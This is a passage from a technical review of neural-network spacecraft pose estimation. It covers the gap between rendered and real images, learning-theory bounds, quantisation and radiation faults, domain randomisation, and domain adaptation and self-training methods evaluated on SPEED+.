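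Another of Dolgov's experiments suggests that the network relied on brightness and similar cues. Randomly varying the brightness, contrast, blur and noise of the training images reduced the lightbox error by about 10 degrees in each of three runs, while the error on rendered images stayed almost the same. The network had evidently been using cues it didn't need, and making them unreliable during training led it to use others that worked better on real photographs. The effect on sunlamp images varied too much between runs to interpret.

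Part of the failure also comes from how the network scales its internal signals. Dolgov's network uses batch normalisation, which subtracts an average from each signal and divides it by a typical spread, both calculated from training images. Real images produce different averages and spreads, so the correction no longer fits. Dolgov recalculated the last block's values from unlabelled photographs, left the trained weights unchanged, and tested the network on other photographs. The mean rotation error fell by 5 degrees on lightbox and 9 on sunlamp. The position error on sunlamp fell from 26–41 per cent of the distance to 18–21 per cent.

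Nothing else changed, so this is good evidence that incorrect scaling caused some of the rotation error. But it accounts for only a small part, because rotation errors remained above 50 degrees on lightbox and 70 degrees on sunlamp. Dolgov calls the network a diagnostic baseline, and its errors are so large that the size of each effect may be different in a network accurate enough to fly.

### Why the standard bound explains failure but rarely predicts it

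Learning theory expresses the problem as an inequality, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in its standard form in 2010. It is simplest for a network h that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the camera is looking at the front of the target:

real error(h) ≤ simulated error(h) + ½·d + λ

Each error is the share of wrong answers. The term λ is the lowest sum of simulated and real error that any single network of the same design could reach. The divergence d measures how different the rendered and real images are for networks of that design. Two such networks disagree on some fraction of the rendered images and some fraction of the real ones, and ½·d is the largest difference between those fractions over all possible pairs of networks.

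The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the network that achieves λ.

1. On real images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two networks disagree.
2. They can disagree on real images at most ½·d more often than on rendered ones.
3. On rendered images, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the simulated error of h, the two errors of h*, which together make λ, and ½·d.

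A good score in simulation shows only that a network makes few errors on rendered images. Suppose one network recognises the front of the target by its shape and another by the renderer's shading. They agree on every rendered image but disagree on many real ones, so the developer cannot tell from the simulated score which of the two they have trained.

KRN did far better on the SPEED+ photographs once it had trained on some of them, so a single network can probably handle both kinds of image, and λ is probably small. The losses are therefore probably due to d. A target with a bent antenna could increase λ instead, because the same image would correspond to one pose in simulation and another in orbit.

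Getting a useful number from the bound is much harder. A large family of networks almost certainly includes one that can tell rendered images from real ones. That network and one that always answers "no" disagree on nearly all images of one kind and almost none of the other. This makes ½·d close to 1, so the bound guarantees only that the error on real images is at most 100 per cent.

Dolgov measured the difference in pixel brightness between rendered and lightbox images as 0.68, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Someone who saw the brightness of a single random pixel could therefore guess which set it came from and be right 84 per cent of the time. A network that sees the whole image should distinguish the two sets far more reliably. Yet Church and Nikolian's network was accurate on those lightbox images after training only on rendered ones. The bound holds in their case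 too, but no one could have predicted their success from it.

Calculating λ also requires labelled real images, which a mission lacks before it flies. Versions of the bound for continuous errors, such as angles, have the same difficulties. All of these bounds apply only to a fixed network and a fixed collection of real images, but a computer fault changes the network and the spacecraft's motion changes the images.

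### From the training computer to the flight computer

Developers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers. Processors for small spacecraft run faster and use less power with fewer bits per number, so engineers round the network's numbers to a smaller set of values, a step called quantisation. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values.

Posso, Bois and Savaria (2024), in *Real-Time Spacecraft Pose Estimation Using Mixed-Precision Quantized Neural Network*, measured the effect on a network that estimates the pose of the Tango spacecraft. They ran the network on a Xilinx chip of a type already used in space.

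| Version | Rotation error (degrees) | Position error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, on a computer | 13.0 | 0.71 |
| 8-bit, on a computer | 13.2 | 0.80 |
| Mostly 3- and 4-bit, on a computer | 18.7 | 0.91 |
| Mostly 3- and 4-bit, on the chip | 18.7 | 0.91 |

The chip's outputs matched the computer's exactly, so the added error came entirely from the number format. Going below 8 bits damaged the rotation estimate. The first layers were the most sensitive, and using fewer than 4 bits for the signals between layers often disrupted training altogether.

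Lotti and colleagues measured the effects of software conversion and rounding separately in five networks prepared for a low-power chip, Google's Edge TPU. Converting the networks to a format for small devices changed the pose error by at most 0.0002. Retraining and rounding them to 8 bits then raised the error by 15 to 25 per cent, for example from 0.0149 to 0.0179 in the smallest network. Even if the whole increase came from rotation, it would be less than 0.2 degrees.

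These conversion losses are small compared with the sim-to-real losses of 2021. But Lotti and colleagues used rendered images, and Posso and colleagues do not report results for photographs separately. Rounding could cause larger losses on poorly lit photographs, where the network may have less margin for error.

A slow processor adds error because the target keeps turning while the computer works. Before rounding, Lotti and colleagues' smallest network processed 0.76 images per second on the board's ordinary processor, or one every 1.3 seconds. A target turning at 1 degree per second would move 1.3 degrees in that time, twice the network's mean rotation error of 0.65 degrees. After rounding, the Edge TPU processed 7.66 images per second, which reduces the movement to about 0.13 degrees. The rounded network would give the better estimate of the target's current orientation, although a navigation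 filter can correct for a known delay.

Predictions of speed can also be wrong. Posso and colleagues expected their chip to process 250 images per second but measured 58.7, because the chip had too little memory to keep data flowing between the network's layers.

### Radiation faults

Radiation can flip a bit in memory. If the bit is part of a network weight, the network calculates with the wrong value until the software reloads the weight. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of about 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ errors per bit per day, measured on the ocean satellite JASON-2. At that rate, a 40 MB program would accumulate about 150 errors a day.

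The circuits that do the calculations hold far fewer bits than memory does. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) estimates 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ errors per day in geostationary orbit for each flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. An accelerator with 20,000 of them would have about one error every six months. The two rates come from different chips and orbits, but the difference is large enough to suggest that unprotected memory is the greater risk.

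Wang and colleagues then copied error patterns from radiation tests into the memory of a satellite computer while it ran a network that classifies photographs of the Earth. One hundred separate bit errors, about 16 hours' worth at the JASON-2 rate, reduced the network's accuracy by 31 to 56 per cent. When some of the errors occurred together in neighbouring bits, as happens when one particle affects several memory cells, the loss was 48 to 96 per cent. Errors in the first layers were especially damaging because every later layer used the corrupted results.

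The loss of accuracy depends heavily on how researchers inject the errors. In the same study, 100 random errors placed in the network without regard to the memory's physical layout reduced accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. A simple simulation of radiation can therefore create another kind of sim-to-real gap by making a network look much safer than it is.

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) aimed a proton beam at a board while it ran a neural network. The board had a chip from the same family as the one Posso and colleagues used, and its main memory had no error correction. The network sorted ten small photographs, in random order, into classes such as "dog" and "ship". Processing stopped seven times, and the fixes ranged from restarting the program to switching the power off and on.

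The network twice kept running but gave wrong results. In the longer episode, it classified 61 images correctly and then labeled the next 39 "bird", although none of the ten photographs showed a bird. It produced results at its normal pace, and the operating system's log, a memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. A scheduled reload of the chip ended the episode after about 0.9 seconds, so it could have lasted longer on a computer that reloads less often.

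All nine events occurred when the beam was wide enough to cover the memory and other parts of the board as well as the chip. This is consistent with memory being the weak point, but Memon and colleagues caution that the wide-beam runs came after the board had already received a radiation dose. The experiment shows that a real particle beam can cause silent failures, but it used a small image classifier, so it doesn't provide a failure rate for pose estimation.

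*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) warns that compressing a network can change how faults spread through it. A radiation test of the original 32-bit network may therefore reveal little about how the 8-bit version will respond to radiation in flight.

### Errors that carry over to the next image

If ten estimates have independent errors of typical size σ, a navigation filter that averages them reduces the error to about 0.32σ. The benefit shrinks when a bad view lasts for several images, because their errors are then related. If any two errors have a correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n estimates is

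σ²·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)/n

If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, for example, averaging ten images reduces the error only to 0.91σ. SPEED+ cannot be used to measure the actual correlation because its poses are random and unrelated. Park and D'Amico describe a companion collection, SHIRT, which contains image sequences from simulated approaches. These sequences can be used to measure how errors persist, but the camera's path is fixed in advance.

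In orbit, a spacecraft steers partly by the network's estimates, so errors in them can change its path. In Dolgov's sunlamp results, the networks' distance estimates increased by only 11 to 33 cm when the true distance to the target increased by 1 m. A spacecraft that relied on such estimates during an approach would measure a third of its true closing speed or less, and might speed up in response. This is an extrapolation from separate photographs, and a well-designed filter would also use its own record of the spacecraft's motion.

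A wrong position estimate can also make another error more likely. If the software uses that estimate to crop the next image, it may cut off part of the target before the network receives the image.

Even when a model's estimates are correct, the robot changes the scene by acting on them. The Naval Research Laboratory's servicing robot carries cameras and lights on its arms, according to DVIDS, so the shadows on the target shift whenever an arm moves. The arm's motion can also set the satellite's solar panels moving, so the engineers had to write flight software to correct for it.

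## How far does domain randomisation close the gap?

Domain randomisation varies the appearance of training images so widely that real images look like one more variation. If shading and texture change from image to image, the network can't use them to recognise a pose and has to rely more on the target's shape.

Domain randomisation comes from robotics. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces it to 1997, when Jakobi proposed completely randomising the parts of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomising the parts that do. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues applied it to camera images, training a network to locate simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, on a table. The colours, lights, clutter and camera position changed with every rendered image, and the textures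 were deliberately unrealistic. On 480 webcam photographs, taken from about a metre away, the average error was about 1.5 cm.

The error on rendered images was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so even in this successful case the error on real images was three to five times larger. The task was also much easier than spacecraft pose estimation. The table had a fixed height and the network did not estimate orientation, which left two unknowns instead of six.

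### The method as an objective

Training with domain randomisation means choosing the network weights θ that minimise

average over p ~ P and s ~ Q of  L( f_θ(R(p, s)), p )

Here p is a pose drawn from a range P, and s is all the other settings of the image, drawn from a range Q. The renderer R turns both into an image, f_θ is the network's output, and L is the penalty for error in that output. Tobin and colleagues used the squared distance between the estimated and true positions. For a keypoint network, L is usually the squared difference between its heatmaps and ideal ones with a small bright spot at each keypoint. Ordinary training is the special case in which s barely varies.

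The method removes shortcuts by drawing s independently of p. When the Sun's direction is random, the same panel brightness can occur at many angles.

The objective is only an average, though. Suppose 1 per cent of the drawn images show the target almost in eclipse, and the network's error on them is 30 degrees higher than on the rest. That raises the mean error by only 0.3 degrees, so training does little to correct it. The objective also doesn't measure error in settings outside Q. *Domain Randomization for Active Pose Estimation* (2019) claims that a very broad range can "ensure" that a network works on real images. Park and D'Amico are more cautious. They note that the method makes it difficult to give any assurance about images from space, and these two limits of the objective support their view.

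### Making one training image

Suppose the software has drawn a pose with the target 6 m away and one antenna pointing towards the camera. This fixes where every keypoint appears in the image. The software then draws the rest:

1. The direction of the Sun determines which panels are bright and where shadows fall.
2. A random texture or colour replaces the clean surfaces of the 3D model.
3. The background becomes black space, stars or part of the Earth.
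4. The exposure makes the whole image darker or brighter, perhaps until some surfaces turn white.
5. A dark or blank patch hides part of the target.
6. Blur and noise imitate an imperfect camera.

The pose label stays the same throughout. A keypoint under the blank patch keeps its coordinates, so the network has to infer its position from the visible parts of the target. The next time this pose comes up, all the other random settings are different. Some operations, such as shifting the crop, move the target in the image, and the software must then move the keypoint labels by the same amount.

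Developers can make the first three random draws in the 3D scene, before rendering. *Deep Learning for Spacecraft Pose Estimation from Photorealistic Rendering* (2019) describes a simulator, built on a video-game engine, that randomises the Earth's rotation, the camera's orientation and the target's pose. Because the engine calculates the light for each scene, highlights and shadows match the Sun's position, but every variation needs a new rendering.

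Altering finished images takes less work, and the software can do it afresh each time the network sees an image. But the result may be physically impossible, since brightening a patch doesn't add the shadows that real light would cast. Most of the spacecraft experiments use this method. Pauly and colleagues regard randomisation as a special case of data augmentation, the general practice of altering training images. In randomisation, the developer aims for enough variety instead of picking changes that suit a particular setting.

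### Randomising texture

Real surfaces have texture that rendered ones lack, and convolutional networks tend to rely on texture more than people do. Style augmentation addresses this by using a separate network, which has learned the styles of many paintings, to repaint the rendered satellite while leaving its outline roughly in place.

Park and colleagues tried domain randomisation on KRN, the network that outputs keypoint coordinates directly. They changed the style of half of the training images, using a mix of a random style and the average style of the rendered images.

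| Test images | Rotation error, plain (degrees) | Rotation error, with styles (degrees) | Position error, plain (m) | Position error, with styles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | 44.5 | 36.1 | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| Sunlamp | 81.0 | 62.9 | 14.64 | 1.32 |
| 25 flight images | 86.0 | 20.6 | 2.64 | 4.06 |

When trained on photographs, KRN had rotation errors of 6.2 degrees on lightbox and 5.3 degrees on sunlamp, which give a rough limit on how far the errors could fall. Measured against that limit, styles closed 22 per cent of the rotation gap on lightbox and 24 per cent on sunlamp.

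The rotation gain on the flight images is far larger, and a few lucky estimates can't explain it. Rotation error on one image can fall by at most 180 degrees, so it must have fallen on at least ten of the 25. The rise in position error on the same images is much weaker evidence, because a single estimate 36 m further off would account for all of it. Position error fell across the thousands of testbed images.

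*Domain Generalization for In-Orbit 6D Pose Estimation* (2024) adds a way to change texture without using a neural network to repaint the image. The method splits an image into waves of different wavelengths and changes their strengths but not their alignment (phase). The alignment largely determines where edges appear, so the satellite keeps its shape and pose.

### Randomising light

Texture randomisation left networks weak in harsh light. Cassinis, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging neural network uncertainty in adaptive unscented Kalman Filter*, therefore painted random patches of light and darkness over the target. Each patch M is a circle whose diameter is between a fifth and a half of the shorter side of the box around the target, and whose strength varies with distance so that it fades. From an image I, the software makes one of three new images:

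I + z₁·M (bright patch),  I − z₁·M (dark patch)  or  I + z₁·M + z₂ (bright patch and a change in overall brightness)

where z₁ and z₂ are random numbers. They altered half of the rendered images this way, and half of those received a dark patch.

The resulting network's rotation error was below 10 degrees on 80 per cent of the lightbox images and below 13 degrees on 80 per cent of the sunlamp images. On the 25 flight images, its mean rotation error was 42.1 degrees without augmentation, 32.1 with noise, blur and similar disturbances, and 13.5 after the light patches were added. With the patches, 15 of the flight images had a mean error of 2.5 degrees, so the other ten must have averaged about 30.

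Cassinis and colleagues also conclude that randomising light works considerably better than randomising texture, but their evidence doesn't support this. They compare their own heatmap network with KRN, a weaker design. They also give KRN's rotation error on the flight images after texture randomisation as 77.5 degrees, but Park and colleagues report 20.6 degrees.

### What made SPNv3 accurate

Park and D'Amico provide the most detailed evidence on how much randomisation contributes, because they varied the augmentations, pretraining and image size separately when designing SPNv3. As a baseline, they altered each rendered image with five operations from a list of ten simple ones, including blur, noise, contrast changes and simulated solar flare.

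They then added three stronger methods: style augmentation, DeepAugment and RandConv. DeepAugment passes the image through another network and disturbs that network's internal signals and weights, which distorts the output image. RandConv applies a filter with random weights and blends the result with the original. The table gives mean rotation errors in degrees, averaged over three training runs of a 22-million-parameter network.

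| Added to the simple operations | Rendered | Lightbox | Sunlamp | 25 flight images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 6.49 | 13.18 | 36.45 |
| Style | 0.69 | 6.16 | 9.80 | 2.40 |
| Style and DeepAugment | 0.71 | 5.66 | 10.30 | 2.20 |
| DeepAugment and RandConv | 0.73 | 4.84 | 9.22 | 3.58 |
| All three | 0.72 | 4.68 | 8.50 | 2.22 |

All three together reduced the error by 28 per cent on lightbox and 36 per cent on sunlamp. Their effects overlap. Style augmentation reduced the sunlamp error by more than 3 degrees on its own, but by only 0.7 degrees when added to the other two. This makes sense if all three have much the same effect of disrupting the texture.

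The drop in flight-image error from 36 to 2 degrees corresponds to about five images in which the satellite's estimated orientation is no longer backwards. Park and D'Amico themselves say the drop carries little statistical weight.

Other design choices mattered at least as much, as the next table shows for networks of the same size. Each arrow points from the error without a given choice to the error with it.

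| Change | Lightbox (degrees) | Sunlamp (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on about 1 million everyday photographs, instead of none | 41.6 → 5.0 | 65.7 → 8.8 |
| A better pretraining method on the same photographs | 6.1 → 5.0 | 13.2 → 8.8 |
| Nearly 14 million photographs instead of 1 million | 5.0 → 4.8 | 8.8 → 8.3 |
| All three strong augmentations | 6.5 → 4.7 | 13.2 → 8.5 |
| Crops 448 pixels wide instead of 224, with larger spots in the ideal heatmaps | 4.8 → 3.2 | 8.3 → 4.5 |

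Pretraining has by far the largest effect. The network without it failed on the photographs despite having every augmentation. Its error was 6.4 degrees even on rendered images, so part of the problem was that it had not learned the task properly. Tobin and colleagues found that a network with random starting weights usually did as well as a pretrained one, but they used a different type of network on a far simpler task. For spacecraft, randomisation seems to work best on a network that already has useful visual features, and the large pretrained encoders of 2026 are consistent with that.

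A convolutional network was more accurate but slower than a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. At about 40 million parameters, the convolutional network had errors of 3.65 degrees on lightbox and 5.19 on sunlamp, compared with 4.32 and 8.11 for the transformer. It took 110 milliseconds per image on the small test board, while the transformer took 23. Park and D'Amico chose the transformer and recovered the lost accuracy with larger crops. With these crops, the 22-million-parameter version took 34 milliseconds.

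They had another reason to avoid the convolutional networks, most of which use batch normalisation, the scaling step that caused trouble in Dolgov's experiments. Replacing batch normalisation in a small pretrained network raised the lightbox error from 7.3 to 12.4 degrees. When they repeated the pretraining with the replacement in place, the error fell to 6.7 degrees, but the pretraining took more than 100 hours on two graphics cards.

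The final 22-million-parameter SPNv3 had errors of 3.04 degrees on lightbox and 4.37 on sunlamp. Averaging the heatmaps of three copies reduced these to 2.69 and 3.88. A single copy's error on rendered images was about 0.47 degrees, so its gap was roughly 2.6 degrees on lightbox and 3.9 on sunlamp, compared with 33 and 46 for HigherHRNet in 2021. Randomisation, pretraining and larger images all contributed to this improvement, and no experiment separates their effects exactly.

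### Randomising a scene learned from photographs

All of these methods start from a 3D model of the target. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, can take its place. It is a network that learns a scene from photographs and represents it as a kind of coloured fog. For any point in space, it gives a density and a colour, and the colour can depend on the viewing direction. To compute a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera into the scene and adds up the colours it meets:

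pixel = Σ Tᵢ·(1 − exp(−σᵢ·δᵢ))·cᵢ

For the i-th point along the ray, σᵢ is the density, cᵢ the colour and δᵢ the distance to the next point. Tᵢ is the share of light that earlier points let through. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the photographs. The software can then produce images from viewpoints that were not photographed.

Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations*, use this to train a pose network without a design model. Their work extends earlier experiments, including *Domain Generalization for 6D Pose Estimation Through NeRF-based Image Synthesis* (2024). They give each photograph a short list of numbers that describes its lighting and affects only the colours, not the density. Changing these numbers changes the light. Adding random noise to the weights that produce the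 colours changes how the surfaces look, often in unrealistic ways. Neither change affects the density, so the shape stays fixed.

The method started with 400 testbed images from a simulated approach under soft light and generated 48,000 new poses in 64 appearances each, about 3 million images. At the reported speed, this takes roughly three days on one graphics card. A second radiance field supplies clean outlines of the target so the software can put the Earth behind it. Without these outlines, the lightbox error was four times as large. The table gives mean rotation errors in degrees for SPNv2, the predecessor of SPNv3.

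| Generated images | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| New viewpoints only | 7.55 | 25.62 |
| New viewpoints, varied lighting | 6.53 | 19.53 |
| New viewpoints, varied colours | 6.31 | 12.90 |
| New viewpoints, varied lighting and colours | 4.80 | 9.01 |

Random colours helped more on sunlamp than the more realistic lighting changes, which supports the original claim that variation need not look real. Training on the 400 images alone had produced a useless network.

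With fewer photographs, the results became worse and erratic. With 100, the errors were 9.66 degrees on lightbox and 11.68 degrees on sunlamp. With 25, they were 19.25 and 14.24 degrees, so the sunlamp error was lower than with 50 photographs (19.00 degrees). The choice of photographs probably matters as well as the number.

This does not yet test transfer from simulation to reality, because the 400 images show the same mockup in the same laboratory as the test images, and Legrand and colleagues did not test on flight images. A mission would also first have to photograph its target from many sides and estimate the pose in each photograph.

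Their experiment with rendered images comes closer. They started with 48,000 of these images and used radiance fields only to vary the appearance. The rotation error fell from 8.90 to 6.75 degrees on lightbox and from 14.56 to 8.96 degrees on sunlamp. SPNv2's training already included many ordinary image alterations, so changing the appearance in three dimensions adds a benefit beyond that of altering finished images.

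### The limits of randomisation

Randomisation can't include an effect that nobody has thought to vary. In the new-viewpoint results, a network trained only on softly lit photographs had more than three times the error under the lamp. Random colours halved that error without imitating sunlight, so randomisation can help even when it leaves out the relevant effect. But Cassinis and colleagues still saw large errors near eclipse and under strong reflections after adding their light patches. Every spacecraft experiment described here also kept the target's shape fixed, so none shows whether randomisation would help with a bent antenna.

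Too much variation could also reduce accuracy. If a patch hides everything that distinguishes two orientations, the network can at best spread the heatmap's brightness over both possible places, and training on many such images may make it less precise on clear ones. The evidence for this is slight. In the SPNv3 study, the strong augmentations raised the error on rendered images from 0.64 to 0.72 degrees but lowered it by several degrees on photographs. Adding DeepAugment to style augmentation made the sunlamp result half a degree worse, but results varied by about that much between runs. None of these studies widened the ranges until accuracy on photographs clearly fell, so they don't show where the useful range ends.

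A more immediate problem is how developers choose the range. According to Park and D'Amico, some of EagerNet's augmentations were designed specifically for the testbed images. Park and D'Amico also compared their own options on the lightbox and sunlamp test sets, as Church and Nikolian later did, so both networks' scores are probably somewhat inflated. In a cleaner test, developers would set every range in advance from the planned orbit and the camera's settings, then test on photographs from another laboratory. The 25 flight images are too few to replace those photographs, and Park and D'Amico reported results on them alongside the testbed scores for most of the options they compared.

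## Does adapting the model to real images help?

Domain randomisation prepares a network for real images without using any. Domain adaptation uses images from the conditions in which the network will operate, so the developer doesn't have to guess what those conditions look like. Adaptation has greatly improved weak networks. On SPEED+, however, the lowest published errors come from Church and Nikolian, who trained only on rendered images.

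The main methods differ in what they need and what they change.

| Method | Real images needed | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial alignment | Many, unlabelled | The network's internal features, so that rendered and real images look alike to it |
| Image translation | Some, unlabelled | The rendered training images, so that they look more like real ones |
| Self-training | Many, unlabelled | The training set, which gains real images labelled with the network's own estimates |
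| Supervised tuning | A few hundred, labelled | The network's weights, using known poses |

### Making rendered and real images look alike

Adversarial alignment adds a second, small network that tries to tell from the main network's features whether an image is rendered or real. The main network trains to minimise

pose error on rendered images − w·(error of the small network)

where w sets the balance between the two goals. The small network trains to reduce its own error, so the main network must remove whatever gives the source of an image away.

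In the first result on SPEED+, alignment reduced KRN's mean rotation error on lightbox images from 44.5 to 33.6 degrees. This was only slightly better than style augmentation, which used no photographs.

Bravo Pérez-Villar and colleagues note that the visible keypoints depend on the pose, so the rendered and real images in training may show different parts of the target. If the real images show mostly the front and the rendered ones show every side, forcing the two sets of features to match can make the model confuse front views with back views. SPEED+ largely avoids this because its rendered images and photographs cover similar poses. The problem could still arise on a mission where the spacecraft follows a fixed approach path and sees only a few sides of its target.

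Image translation changes the pictures instead. CycleGAN, a common tool for this, learns to make rendered images look like photographs without needing matched pairs. The pose label stays valid as long as the translation preserves the satellite's shape. Lotti (2023), in *Improving satellite pose estimation across domain gap with generative adversarial networks*, trained a translator on a small subset of SPEED+ and used it on the whole rendered set. The median pose error on photographs fell by a factor of 1.4 to 5, though the median is a poor measure of flips. Bravo Pérez-Villar and colleagues warn that translation transfers overall light and contrast but often misses reflections and sensor noise, and may add artefacts.

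### Self-training, step by step

In self-training, the network labels real images itself and then trains on those labels. This would achieve little if the labels were simple copies of its output. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Domain Gap in Satellite Pose Estimation*, used geometry to improve them. The satellite's shape and the camera are the same in rendered and real images, so a given pose puts the keypoints in the same places in both. Their team, lava1302, won the sunlamp category of the 2021 competition with this method:

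1. They reconstructed a 3D model of Tango from rendered images, since the organisers had not released one, and marked eleven keypoints and five parts (the body, the solar panel and three antennas).
2. They translated the rendered images with CycleGAN and trained a network on them to locate the keypoints and outline the parts. Adversarial alignment made the outlines for photographs resemble those for rendered images.
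3. The network located the keypoints in each unlabelled photograph, and a PnP solver looked for a pose that fitted them.
4. They kept the pose only if at least eight of the eleven keypoints agreed with it.
5. For each accepted photograph, they projected all eleven keypoints and the part outlines from the fitted pose. These projections became the new labels.
6. They trained the network again on the rendered images and the newly labelled photographs, then returned to step 3.

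Suppose glare makes the network misplace two antenna tips, but the other nine keypoints fit a single pose. The photograph passes the check, and the new labels put the two tips at the positions computed from that pose. The network then learns what an antenna tip looks like in glare without anyone labelling the photograph by hand.

Wang and colleagues hand-labelled 100 lightbox and 50 sunlamp photographs to compare versions of the model. The table gives mean rotation errors in degrees after the first training and after each of two rounds of self-training.

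| Version | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| Translated images, no alignment | 36.1 → 21.7 → 24.5 | 39.4 → 30.2 → 29.1 |
| With alignment of features | 20.6 → 15.1 → 10.9 | 32.2 → 16.5 → 11.2 |
| With alignment of part outlines, labels copied from the network's output | 16.7 → 11.1 → 11.8 | 8.9 → 6.3 → 5.2 |
| With alignment of part outlines, labels from the fitted pose | 16.7 → 10.8 → 10.5 | 8.9 → 5.3 → 4.7 |

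Self-training helped in every version, and alignment helped much more here than it had for KRN. The evidence that the geometric labels themselves help is weak. The final error was 1.2 degrees lower with them on lightbox and 0.5 degrees lower on sunlamp, but with so few photographs, a single 180-degree flip could account for either difference.

Doubling the resolution of the heatmaps, a change unrelated to adaptation, produced a larger gain. It reduced the errors on the hand-labelled photographs from 10.5 to 3.2 degrees on lightbox and from 4.7 to 1.6 on sunlamp. The team's official competition errors, on all the photographs, were higher, at 6.66 and 2.73 degrees. The two sets of figures may come from slightly different versions of the network, but the hand-labelled photographs were probably also easier than average, because a person has to be able to see the keypoints to label them.

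### How a wrong label survives the check

The check in step 4 measures whether the keypoints agree with each other, but they can agree on a wrong pose. If the network mistakes one side of a nearly symmetric satellite for the other, all eleven keypoints may fit the flipped pose well. The photograph then enters the training set with a wrong label, and the next round of training makes the network more likely to repeat the mistake.

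Bravo Pérez-Villar and colleagues used a stricter check. Their network has two outputs that each locate the keypoints. For each output, a solver took the seven strongest keypoints and looked for a pose that fitted them to within 2 pixels. They accepted a photograph only if the solver found a pose for both outputs. This removes many poor estimates, but they did not compare the two poses, and two outputs of one network can easily make the same flip.

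In *DOPER*, Hadfield, Degirmenci and Tremblay (2026) avoid teaching the network precise keypoints that may be wrong. They point out that a wrong symmetric pose can still produce only a small difference between located and projected keypoints. For single images, their system therefore takes keypoint labels only from rendered images, and takes a box around the target and a rough orientation from real ones. The orientation can still be wrong, but every batch also contains rendered images with exact labels, which limit how far the network can drift.

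After eight generations of this training on SPEED+, gross failures fell from 461 to 14 on lightbox and from 153 to 2 on sunlamp. So wrong labels don't have to ruin the training, at least when most of the network's first estimates are right. But more rounds don't always help. The sunlamp score was slightly worse in the last generation than in the one before, and the first version in Wang and colleagues' table got worse on lightbox in its second round. A developer would have needed the true poses to detect either change.

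### What a few labelled images add

In *Bridging the Synthetic-Real Gap* (2025), Singh, Chenni and colleagues measured how much a small number of labelled photographs helps. They trained on 47,966 rendered images plus 250 or 500 photographs from one of the two SPEED+ sets, and kept 2,200 sunlamp and 6,200 lightbox photographs for testing. The table gives mean rotation errors in degrees.

| Training | Lightbox, 250 labelled | Lightbox, 500 labelled | Sunlamp, 250 labelled | Sunlamp, 500 labelled |
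|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 34.5 | 29.5 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| Rendered images, then photographs | 17.3 | 13.1 | 21.0 | 11.1 |
| Both together, with adversarial alignment | 17.4 | 11.3 | 17.0 | 9.5 |
| Both together, with alignment and a second output | 11.6 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 7.8 |

Training on rendered images alone gave errors of 65.9 degrees on lightbox and 76.1 degrees on sunlamp, so even ordinary tuning on 250 photographs removed more than 70 per cent of the error. In the best method, the second output also takes as input whether an image is rendered or real. Training penalises any advantage this gives it over the first output, which pushes the network towards features that work equally well for both kinds of image.

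The separate test photographs make this a cleaner design than most, although they show the same mockup in the same laboratory. But the network was weak. Its best errors are about five to eight times those of Church and Nikolian, who used no photographs, even though both studies gave their networks perfect crops. The results therefore show that a few hundred labels can substantially improve a network that transfers badly, but not how much they would add to a good one.

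### How much adaptation adds to a strong network

Before adapting their network, Hadfield and colleagues added 10,000 new rendered images with random directional light and simulated lens flare. This reduced the pose error from 0.201 to 0.123 on lightbox and from 0.202 to 0.103 on sunlamp. Adaptation then reduced it to 0.047 on lightbox and 0.058 on sunlamp. The new images account for about half of the total improvement on lightbox and two thirds on sunlamp.

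Those final scores are close to EagerNet's, which Hadfield and colleagues list as 0.039 and 0.059, and EagerNet used no photographs. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Object Pose Estimation with Contrastive Alignment* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) introduces CAPLR, which pairs rendered and real images that seem to show similar poses, aligns the features of small regions instead of whole images, and favours labels that stay stable during training. This addresses the objection that alignment mixes up different views. CAPLR's errors are 3.54 degrees on lightbox and 5.77 on sunlamp, roughly twice EagerNet's.

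Adaptation can still help a strong network. The best evidence is from Bergia and colleagues, whose large network improved by about a fifth on both sets after further training on unlabelled photographs. Nobody has reported adapting Church and Nikolian's more accurate network in the same way, so it's unclear how much that would improve it.

### Learning during the approach

All of these methods need real images, which are usually unavailable before the mission. They could run once the spacecraft has reached its target, but most of them also need the rendered images. Liu (2024), in *Revisiting the Domain Gap Issue in Non cooperative Spacecraft Pose Tracking*, objects to adversarial training because the servicing spacecraft would have to store those images. At one byte per pixel, the 47,966 rendered training images in SPEED+ would take about 110 GB at full size, or 2.4 GB as 224-pixel crops.

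In *Online Supervised Training of Spaceborne Vision during Proximity Operations*, Park and D'Amico (2023) train the network on new images as they arrive, without stored images. The spacecraft already runs a navigation filter that tracks the target's relative orbit, orientation and rotation. For each training image, the network locates the keypoints, the filter updates its estimate, and the software projects the keypoints from that estimate to make the label. The network then takes one training step on that image. Images arrive every five seconds and the network trains on every tenth, so a two-orbit approach of 2,371 images allows about 237 steps.

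The filter makes better labels than the network alone because it knows how the target moves. A satellite can't turn around in five seconds, so a sudden flip conflicts with the filter's prediction. The filter compares each measured keypoint y with its prediction ŷ, taking the expected uncertainty S into account, and rejects the keypoint if

(y − ŷ)ᵀ·S⁻¹·(y − ŷ)

is too large. If a keypoint is 18 pixels from its predicted place along a direction in which the expected spread is 3 pixels, the result is 36, which is very unlikely for an ordinary error. The label still includes the rejected keypoint, but at the position that the filter considers correct.

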